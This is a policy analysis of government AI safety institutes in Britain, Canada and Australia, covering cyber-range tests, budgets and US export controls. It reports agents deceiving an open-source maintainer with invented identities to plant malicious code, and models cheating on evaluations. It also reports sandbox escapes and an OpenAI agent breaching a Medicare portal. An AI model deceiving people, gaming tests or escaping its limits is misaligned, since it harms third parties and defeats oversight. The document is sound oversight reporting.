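According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took three times as long.

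AISI was most surprised that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

### How far to trust the result

AISI listed many caveats. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no human or AI watched for intruders and responded to them. A standard Windows security feature was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now depend on.

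The most awkward caveat is that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had no passwords, but AISI concedes that they started in the position of an attacker already partly inside the network. The reviewers missed the error. AISI will correct it in the next version, which will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside it.

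AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", even though an error made the test easier. The result probably underestimates what the models can do, because AISI did not try bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide. But it could overestimate how often they would break into a real company, which may have a security team that notices an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The comparison between models is the most reliable part. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it presumably started from the same favourable position.

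The NCSC interpreted the result similarly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was neither proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

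That advice came out alongside AISI's results, so a finding went straight to the agency that tells British companies how to defend themselves. The US institute has similar links to American agencies. AISI cannot replace those links, but its work can be useful in Britain without them.

Zero Energy also shows how quickly AISI's tests become too easy. Models that solve a range in every run can only be compared by time and cost. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that in November 2025 AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and that in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, task length more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range. AISI has been building a series of harder ranges since April, so it does not start from nothing each time. But an institute that also took on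 the US institute's testing would need to build new tests at least this quickly and run more of them.

Scores also need checking by hand. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Somebody has to read what an agent did over many hours to catch this. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to make that easier.

### Did the results come before release?

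AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, and AISI published the result about two weeks later, on 1 December.

Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours would take about a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in only four days. Automated ranges have an advantage over uplift studies because they can be run in parallel like this.

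The timing for GPT-6 Astra is less clear. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, almost three months before the Zero Energy results, and the published accounts don't give the dates of AISI's range tests on it. AISI did have the model before launch for another test, a full simulation in which it gave Astra a cyber task and watched whether the model would, without being asked, attack the software supply chain of targets outside the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began.

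Customers and foreign governments therefore got no warning from AISI before either launch. OpenAI and British ministers, who normally get AISI's findings first, may have been warned. It is unclear whether the Zero Energy result affected the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI already puts both Astra models at the "critical" cyber level of its own risk framework, and it did not comment on the result. A finding about a danger the company has already acknowledged may be unlikely to change its decision when it arrives only a few days before launch.

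### Evidence from outside cyber

AISI's test of safeguards shows that it can also work on a large scale outside cyber. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to get round the safeguards of 22 models. These produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, and every model was vulnerable.

The last of those findings matters more than the average, because a patient attacker can try 29 times, or 2,900, and will presumably share any method that works. But the test is a limited guide to release decisions. The models are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards are weakest or whether any were unreleased at the time. Readers also learn little about severity from the count, because a harmful behaviour might be anything from a rude answer to real help with a weapon.

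AISI's work on particular safeguards, such as OpenAI's biological protections, is more informative about severity. Its latest biological research needs no agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic. In October 2026 it examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but it might not last if somebody trained the model further. In another study that month, AISI investigated whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection than intended.

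AISI has also tested models for misaligned behaviour before release. In November 2025 it reported on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, along with two earlier Claude models. AISI's work outside cybersecurity is broad, but it has published fewer figures for particular unreleased models than it has in cybersecurity. The case for AISI taking over biological and chemical testing before release rests more on its methods and staff than on results outsiders can check.

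### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

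In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to get other people and automated systems to run harmful instructions. One agent left messages and account details in public, which later agents found and used. AISI found limited real-world effects but no serious harm.

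Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. AISI was unsure when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its targets were real. If the agent thought they were part of a fictional exercise, the episode is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, although the maintainer would have been just as exposed.

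AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and had switched off some of their safety filters. It had not explicitly told them what they must not do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The agents therefore did not break out of a sealed environment, unlike the models in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three in which a model got into a real organisation's systems from an environment that should have been sealed, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

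AISI had good reason to know about the danger. In March it had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape from sandboxes, the isolated environments in which testers run them. In April it had reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Yet it noticed the problem only on July 28th, the last day of the test, when its security team saw unusual data leaving the research systems. It then contained the incident in about an hour.

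### Who covered the pause?

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, monitor tests while they run, and re-examine how it designs tests and their environments. It had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, by the end of September and could then resume most evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Agents ran Zero Energy without any internet connection.

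The pause lasted about two months, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that later solved Zero Energy, reached its first customers in the middle of it. AISI still ran its simulated supply-chain test of that model, but its first published result for GPT-6 Astra on a cyber range is the one from December. The White House request, which cut off AISI's access to new models for 17 days, also came before most testing resumed.

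No other government institute has said publicly that it took over the paused tests, though other bodies might have covered some of the gap without saying so. The US institute was still testing models internally. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models. Stanciuc (2026) reported this in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* on the day that AISI disclosed its incident. But those tests were for the American government, which was publishing little, so the British would have learned of any overlap with the paused tests only if the Americans told them.

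Private testers were another possibility, and OpenAI used Irregular to test GPT-6 Astra. But Irregular had supplied the faulty environment in Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI said its own models had reached the public internet from an Irregular test in the same way. Irregular said it had since added safeguards.

In the summer of 2026, a government institute, a private tester and two developers all had trouble containing the same generation of models within a few weeks of each other. A second institute with similar test environments might have had to pause at the same time. This weakens a common argument for having several institutes, that one can step in when another stops. The argument works if they stop for separate reasons, such as a budget cut in one country. A useful backup would need spare staff and secure facilities that somebody had already checked.

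### Should AISI move beyond testing before release?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they want it to put more of its effort elsewhere. They worry that its current way of working depends on access that companies can no longer guarantee, as the 17 days showed, and that other public bodies and American nonprofits increasingly compete with it.

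They also propose that AISI support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms paid to test and check AI systems. AISI could help set the standard for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet it. The government estimates that the industry could reach nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion now. That estimate assumes the government takes the right measures, and the government has a reason to favour a high figure.

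They also want AISI to lead research that needs a neutral party, because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Examples are how to verify AI systems, and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Neither subject depends much on early access to models.

The 2026 incidents are a further argument for a change, because they show that a test shortly before release can come too late. Some of the models that got out of hand did so during tests, and one of the three from Anthropic was an internal research prototype. AISI's work on developers' internal monitors, and the technical practices it recommended to developers in October, deal with this earlier stage. This work still requires close relations with the companies, perhaps closer than release testing does.

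But the state has national security expertise, which UK AISI cited in 2024 to justify state testing. Zero Energy shows the value of that expertise, because the NCSC helped review the range and then turned the results into public advice. An assurance firm might have built a similar network, but its findings would have carried less weight with British companies.

Moving to testing after release would also leave AISI partly dependent on the developers. AISI measured the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, and only OpenAI can supply those versions, before or after launch.

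If AISI tested models after release, the loss would depend on who uses the results. Defenders could tolerate a delay of a few weeks. Haigh, citing AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the leading closed ones and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, so companies would still have some months to prepare. The developer would lose more, because it could no longer fix a flaw before customers had the product. A government that wanted to object to a launch would also lose more. The loss would be greatest for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

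The public record so far includes repairs to safeguards but no delayed launches. If early access achieves only repairs, Cavanaugh and Camilleri have a strong case for spending less on it. But repairs before launch are worth having, and a company is unlikely to publicize a delay caused by a government tester.

If the UK institute is to stand in for the US one, the case for keeping release tests central is stronger, because other bodies could more easily take over the research and assurance work. If AISI let its agreements lapse and its staff fell out of practice at testing a model within a few days, both would be hard to rebuild. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. These staff would have to take on any tests the US institute dropped.

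## How much can the Canadian and Australian institutes do?

Neither institute could currently take over the US institute's tests of unreleased models. There is no public record of either having tested one. Their combined budget is about 15% of the UK institute's but slightly more than the US institute's, so money only partly explains why they couldn't replace it. Canada set up its institute mainly to fund research, and Australia set up its own mainly to advise other parts of government. But the Australian government now plans a law that would require developers to let independent evaluators examine their models, which the voluntary agreements cannot do.

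### Canada's institute has three parts

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says its goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced systems and act on them. Its examples of these risks are impersonation and fraud using AI-generated content, and systems that are dangerous or hinder human oversight. Its mandate includes testing models, but when it opened, the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to ask for models before release (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*).

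Three organisations share the Canadian institute's work. An office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, coordinates policy and deals with other countries. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs projects that the government chooses. CIFAR makes grants to researchers, who propose their own topics. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists the institute's priorities for 2025–26 as assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how the systems work and interact with the real world, and developing techniques for making them safer.

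The research council's part comes closest to the US institute's work. By the time of the briefing, it had started 13 projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for models. Developing benchmarks takes some of the skills needed to test a model before release. But these examples do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons, the three fields where a gap in American testing would matter most.

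CIFAR receives C$27 million of the institute's five-year, C$50 million budget. In 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten received small grants for speculative research. The other two were longer collaborations, one on AI-generated evidence in the courts and one on models that treat speakers of some dialects unfairly. CIFAR's funding also helps Canada's three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Toronto and Montréal, hire scientists who study safety.

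Some of this research does involve testing models. The Vector Institute in Toronto assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, and Mila in Montréal studies the risks of companion chatbots. Both projects provide information about products people use, but neither measures whether a new model could help someone attack a network or make a pathogen.

Grants are also a poor way to organise release tests, which have to fit the developer's timetable and stay confidential. A researcher with a grant chooses the question, works for months or years, and publishes when the work is ready. The government could borrow researchers from CIFAR's programme, where Davidson counts more than 55 experts, but it would have to arrange security clearances, contracts and secure computers for them before the first model arrived.

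Public descriptions of the Canadian institute do not include its staff numbers or computing power. The 2024 federal budget that funded it also provided about C$2 billion for AI computing generally, so a shortage of hardware in Canada is probably not the main obstacle.

### What Canada has examined so far

The ministerial briefing names only one developer as a partner, the Toronto company Cohere. In 2025, Cohere signed a memorandum with the Canadian institute on safety research and testing. Cohere is not one of the five companies that have agreements with the US institute, so this memorandum would not help Canada replace American tests.

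The Canadian institute gained unusual access to OpenAI in 2026, but not to test models before release. In February a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the killer from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the killer had opened a second account. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, met OpenAI's chief executive in March and warned the company that all options were on the table. The government then said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office. By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

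The episode shows that an angry government can gain access to an American company's internal workings without a statute. But the institute was examining how OpenAI handles dangerous users of a product already on sale. Such a review needs lawyers and people who understand policing as much as AI engineers, and it provides little evidence of whether OpenAI would give the institute its next model.

Mythos Preview, which the UK institute tested that same month, is a better comparison. Solomon met Anthropic's representatives about the model in April and called the discussions constructive and ongoing. He praised the company for giving the model to defenders first, according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). His statement did not mention any test by the Canadian institute. The Canadian government apparently had to rely on what Anthropic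 and the British told it.

The Canadian institute has published less under its own name than the UK institute. It takes part in joint tests with other countries, and with Australia it leads the Network's research on synthetic content. Its first blog post appeared on 8 July 2026, about 20 months after the institute opened. The post gives evaluators useful advice on what to report so that others can understand and trust their results, but it doesn't report the results of an evaluation.

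### What changed in Canada in 2026

On 13 October 2026 Canada and the UK renewed a partnership they had announced in May 2024. The two institutes will regularly exchange information on what advanced models can do and how to test them. They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

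The statement describes the partnership as combining Canada's strengths in research with the UK's expertise in testing and evaluation. The two governments therefore seem to have divided the work so that Britain does most of the testing. That is sensible as long as Britain can get access to the models, but Canada has no comparable team to take over if it can't.

On 3 December Solomon announced C$2 million in new money for the institute to research cyber defence, days after the government said that an attack on an online export control system had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. The money is meant to pay for new defences, a better understanding of attacks that use AI, more secure AI agents and earlier detection of threats, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). This moves the institute towards one of the three fields that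 matter most for a replacement. But C$2 million is a small sum, and studying how to defend against attacks is different from measuring which attacks a new model can carry out.

Outside its institute, Canada is investing C$150 million in efforts by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian computer scientist, to build a safer kind of AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). That is three times the institute's five-year budget. The work might eventually produce tools that testers could use, but its purpose is to build a different system, not to examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

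The Canadian government wants models to be tested before release. In September, Solomon discussed an international "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers and said it would evaluate models before they came out, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board did not exist then, and in December he would not say whether it would definitely be created. Canada appears to be pursuing pre-release testing more through this proposal than through its own institute.

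### Australia's institute is a branch of a department

The Australian institute is a branch of the technology and digital policy division in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law describe the plan for the institute in some detail. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), the first of these papers, is a submission to ministers from the week of the public announcement. Another followed in February 2026.

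The plan gives the institute four teams:

- one tracks developments in AI, emerging risks and actual harms;
- one tests advanced systems and does research on their safety;
- one advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence community;
- one manages relations with regulators and follows up whether they have acted on a risk.

Only the second team would test models before release. The institute has no statutory powers, and the February paper states that it is not a compliance or enforcement body. The institute also does not advise the public directly. A separate organisation, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

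The government's mid-year budget update gave the Australian institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, followed by A$7.9 million from 2029–30 to keep it going. The department's papers confirm the four-year period. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* gives a slightly different four-year total of A$29.9 million, and Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gives A$29.4 million.

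The department expected its more complex work, including in-house tests of the most advanced models, to begin by 30 April 2026. The most detailed public account of what followed is *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney in July by Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology. Charlton said the institute was already "testing frontier AI models with technical partners" and had begun doing so in its first month of operations. He called it a national testing capability, not a think tank.

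As the minister launching the institute, Charlton had good reason to describe it generously, and he left out details that would show how much it can do. He did not name the models, say whether any were unreleased, or give any results. It is also unclear who did most of the work. The institute has its own technical specialists, but its technical partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Either could have supplied much of the skill and equipment.

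The people Charlton named are a better reason for confidence. Kate Conroy, who runs the institute, is a philosopher who led work on AI for the Royal Australian Air Force. Professor Paul Salmon joined in July to lead research on safety science, and other staff have worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. Those from the UK institute would know how to run a release test. The department has not made clear how many people work at the institute, and a team this new may depend on two or three of them.

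The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute mentions memorandums of understanding with "frontier AI labs". The British and American institutes get their models through such memorandums. But the page describes the purpose only as collaboration on safety and security, and does not name the companies. The memorandums might provide for early access to models without safeguards, or for little more than regular meetings. Until the institute publishes the terms or the results of a test, outsiders should not assume that it has the same access as its British counterpart.

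The institute also signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts in May 2026. Under the British agreement, the two countries share findings on the capabilities of advanced models, research new risks and work on good practice in testing, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. It also allows for staff exchanges. Charlton expected the experience of the UK institute's first years to "flow directly into ours". An institute that borrows tested methods could save years of development, but it would still need access to models to use them on.

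Australia cannot rely on having access even to released models. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* reports that Australian researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced models in June 2026, when American export controls restricted those models to US nationals.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent running on a prototype model still in training got round the restrictions OpenAI had put on it and entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public could use the portal to look up statistics, but the agent reached a section that held private files. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, later called the direct implications of the breach minor. The information the agent took has since become public, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety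 regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. It then e-mailed a general inbox that officials check once a day, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported. The company apologised for the breach and for its slow response. The Australian Federal Police did not open a criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. It is not clear that the agent or the company broke any Australian law.

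The government ordered a rapid review by several of its agencies, accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, and on 10 November announced plans for a new AI safety regulator. The regulator would enforce a set of duties on every company with frontier models that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists them. Companies would have to:

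- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish the framework they use to manage safety and security;
- keep up with new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The third duty would change the Australian institute's position most. Officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments, and the regulator could impose significant penalties on a company that refused them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian institute, the smallest of the four, would then have legal backing to examine American models, while the British institute would still need the companies' permission.

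But this is still only a plan. The government has not published a draft law and expects to introduce one in 2027. It has not set the threshold at which a model counts as "frontier" or said how large the penalties would be. It also has not settled whether an evaluation must come before release, or whether companies must provide a version without safeguards. If the law lets a company wait until a model is on sale and then hand over the public version, the institute will learn little more than it could with an ordinary subscription.

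The plan may also be weakened. According to IDM, an earlier minister spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and the government dropped them after he lost the job in May 2025. The breach has made the subject far more urgent, and Albanese had committed to national AI standards in July, before he knew of it. But companies will have months to argue for narrower duties.

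It is also unclear who would do the work. When the government announced the plan, Prins Ralson, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" A legal duty would presumably apply to every frontier company, and each of them releases several models a year. If its budget stays the same, the institute would have to test only a few models, rely on the British institute's results or hire private testers.

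A test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the breach. The duties to maintain security during development and report incidents quickly address that danger more directly. Britain would also benefit if Australia passed these reports on, and this might be the most useful thing an Australian law could do for Australia's allies in the short term.

### The two budgets compared with Britain's

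The four countries announce their spending in different currencies and over different periods, so the table converts everything to US dollars per year. The totals are approximate because they use a rounded rate of 70 US cents for both the Canadian and the Australian dollar.

| Institute | Funding | Per year, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian: grants through CIFAR | C$27 million over five years | $3.8 million |
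| Canadian: government office and National Research Council | C$23 million over five years | $3.2 million |
| Australian | A$29.8 million over four years | $5.2 million |
| Canadian and Australian together | – | $12.2 million |
| US | $10 million a year | $10 million |
| UK | about A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | about $80 million |

Weatherall reports A$460 million for Britain, which matches the Associated Press's annual figure if the sum covers four years. The table leaves out the C$2 million that Canada added in December, but including it would make little difference.

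The Canadian and Australian institutes together spend about 15% of what Britain's does. Without CIFAR's grants, they spend about $8.4 million a year, or roughly a tenth of Britain's spending. This is the fairer comparison for testing, although both budgets overstate what is spent on tests. The $8.4 million also has to cover policy advice, diplomacy and monitoring, and Britain's institute spends some of its money on grants to outside researchers.

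The amount that reaches Australian testers is likely to be smaller still. If the institute split its money equally among its four teams, the team that tests models would get about $1.3 million a year. That would pay for eight or nine people at a full cost of $150,000 each, and nothing else, compared with over 100 technical staff at the UK institute. The department said it would prioritize hiring technical experts, so the testing team's actual share may be larger.

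The funding gap between the British institute and the other two is about to widen. On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million (about $160 million) for its institute, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. Spread over four years, the increase alone would be more than three times the Canadian and Australian budgets combined.

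Australian politicians have argued about whether their institute has enough money. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that senators heard at a hearing that it would operate on a fraction of what similar bodies abroad receive. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that it would have features comparable to theirs and could deal with the risks. Singapore, a much smaller country, gives its institute about A$11 million a year, roughly 50% more than Australia does.

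In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations, April 2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed A$100 million a year (about $70 million), which would be close to the British budget before its latest increase. Chaney argued that the UK institute gets early access to models because it is well funded, and pointed out that Britain had been able to test Mythos but Australia had not.

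Money can't fully explain that, because the US institute gets early access on a far smaller budget than Britain's. Britain also made its first arrangements with developers in 2023, long before Australia had an institute. Chaney is more convincing about what happens after a developer agrees to give early access, because an institute with a handful of testers might not be able to do much with it in a week.

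There is less evidence of what experts consider adequate funding than the debate might suggest. Weatherall, who attended the Sydney forum where Charlton spoke, reports strong support there for a significantly larger budget, but people who go to an AI safety forum are likely to favour spending more on AI safety. A survey reported by Cyber Daily can't show how much money the institute needs, because it asked what would attract the respondents or people like them to a job there. For 67.9%, the chance to make strong international connections would be a driving factor, and a clear mission to identify catastrophic risks was another attraction.

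### Could they specialise instead?

Despite their smaller budgets, the Canadian and Australian institutes could each reasonably choose one kind of test, become better at it than anyone else, and leave the rest to the UK institute. Both countries have already begun to specialise, whether or not they planned to.

Australia's most distinctive project is about what happens when many AI agents interact. Its institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on a framework for risks that no agent or company causes alone. For example, they are studying how a malicious instruction or false statement from one agent might spread through a network of agents. The need for this work became clearer soon after Charlton described it, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing agents one at a time before release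 could miss this kind of behaviour.

The institute is also supporting a CSIRO project, with British partners, on how people can oversee and check very capable systems. In Canada, the obvious specialities are synthetic content, testing in several languages, and the reporting standards that the July blog post began to set out. None of this work would stop if an American developer refused early access to a model, because researchers can do most of it with released or open-weight models.

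But the same feature limits how much specialising would help if the US institute stopped testing. Other countries would miss its tests on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and its tests of unreleased models. A Canadian expert on deepfakes cannot fill in for an American biologist. To be useful replacements, the Canadian and Australian institutes would have to specialise in those fields and then get access to unreleased models.

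Cyber testing is the most realistic choice for both institutes. The Australian institute already works with the Signals Directorate, and Canada's December funding is for cyber research. Most of the cost of testing is in building a cyber range. A team of eight or nine could perhaps build and maintain one range of its own, or use British ranges to test models that the UK institute had no time for. Biology would be harder, because uplift studies need laboratories, volunteers and months of work.

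Specialising would also require the two governments to give their institutes fewer tasks, but Australia has been adding them. Conroy plans to deal with both immediate harms to vulnerable Australians and the risks of the most advanced models. The institute is supposed to advise regulators on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination law, and the November plan would add assessments of every frontier developer. IDM had already argued that the budget was too small for the institute's original tasks.

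Agreements with other institutes could make a narrow role more attractive to good staff. The survey suggests that many of the people Australia wants to hire care about international connections, and Australia's agreement with Britain already allows staff exchanges. An Australian who spent six months on the British cyber team would learn to run the same tests and know whom to call for help. Canada and Britain have so far agreed only to explore such exchanges.

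## Will American developers give unreleased models to foreign governments?

American developers regularly give unreleased models to the UK institute, as long as the US government doesn't object. In 2026 it objected twice. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. In September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. The White House has since dropped that request, but it could make another. An allied institute therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's.

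### The June block on foreign nationals

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model the company had just released. Fable 5 was open to general users, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls on a particular frontier model. American controls had for years focused on the chips and tools that power AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

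The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including those on Anthropic's staff, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

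The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review identifies the legal basis as Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The bureau did not send the decision to other agencies for review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the rules didn't require it to.

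These rules may not cover everything a foreign tester does. Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad prompts a model and receives a reply. Most outside testing works this way, with the model staying on the developer's servers. A developer could argue in court that such tests need no licence. But Anthropic complied the same day, and other companies would probably also comply first and argue later.

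Officials apparently worried that users could bypass ("jailbreak") the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing the problem down. It had worked with both the US government and the UK institute in the weeks before the launch, but still received an order from another part of the US government a few days later.

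The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained Fable 5 the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Developers would find it hard to prepare for that test. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the US government had no set process for approving frontier models, so a developer couldn't tell an ally in advance how long approval would take.

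The block applied to Canadians and Australians too. The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, and the published accounts mention no exemption for allied governments or their testers. The Australian Academy of Science confirmed that Australian researchers and companies lost access. The department's first exceptions were for American organisations. Membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance seems to have made no difference. AISI did have Mythos 5 by late July, when it used the model in the cyber challenge that went wrong.

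### The September request, by date

Anthropic did not give AISI its next model in this line, Mythos 5.1. The company's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). NDTV Profit reported that AISI received no explanation. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access but said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

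On 22 September Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met President Trump in New York. Burnham was using the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety and regulation. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 23 September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal.

According to CNA, Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

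On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced the reversal in a speech in London on 12 October. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

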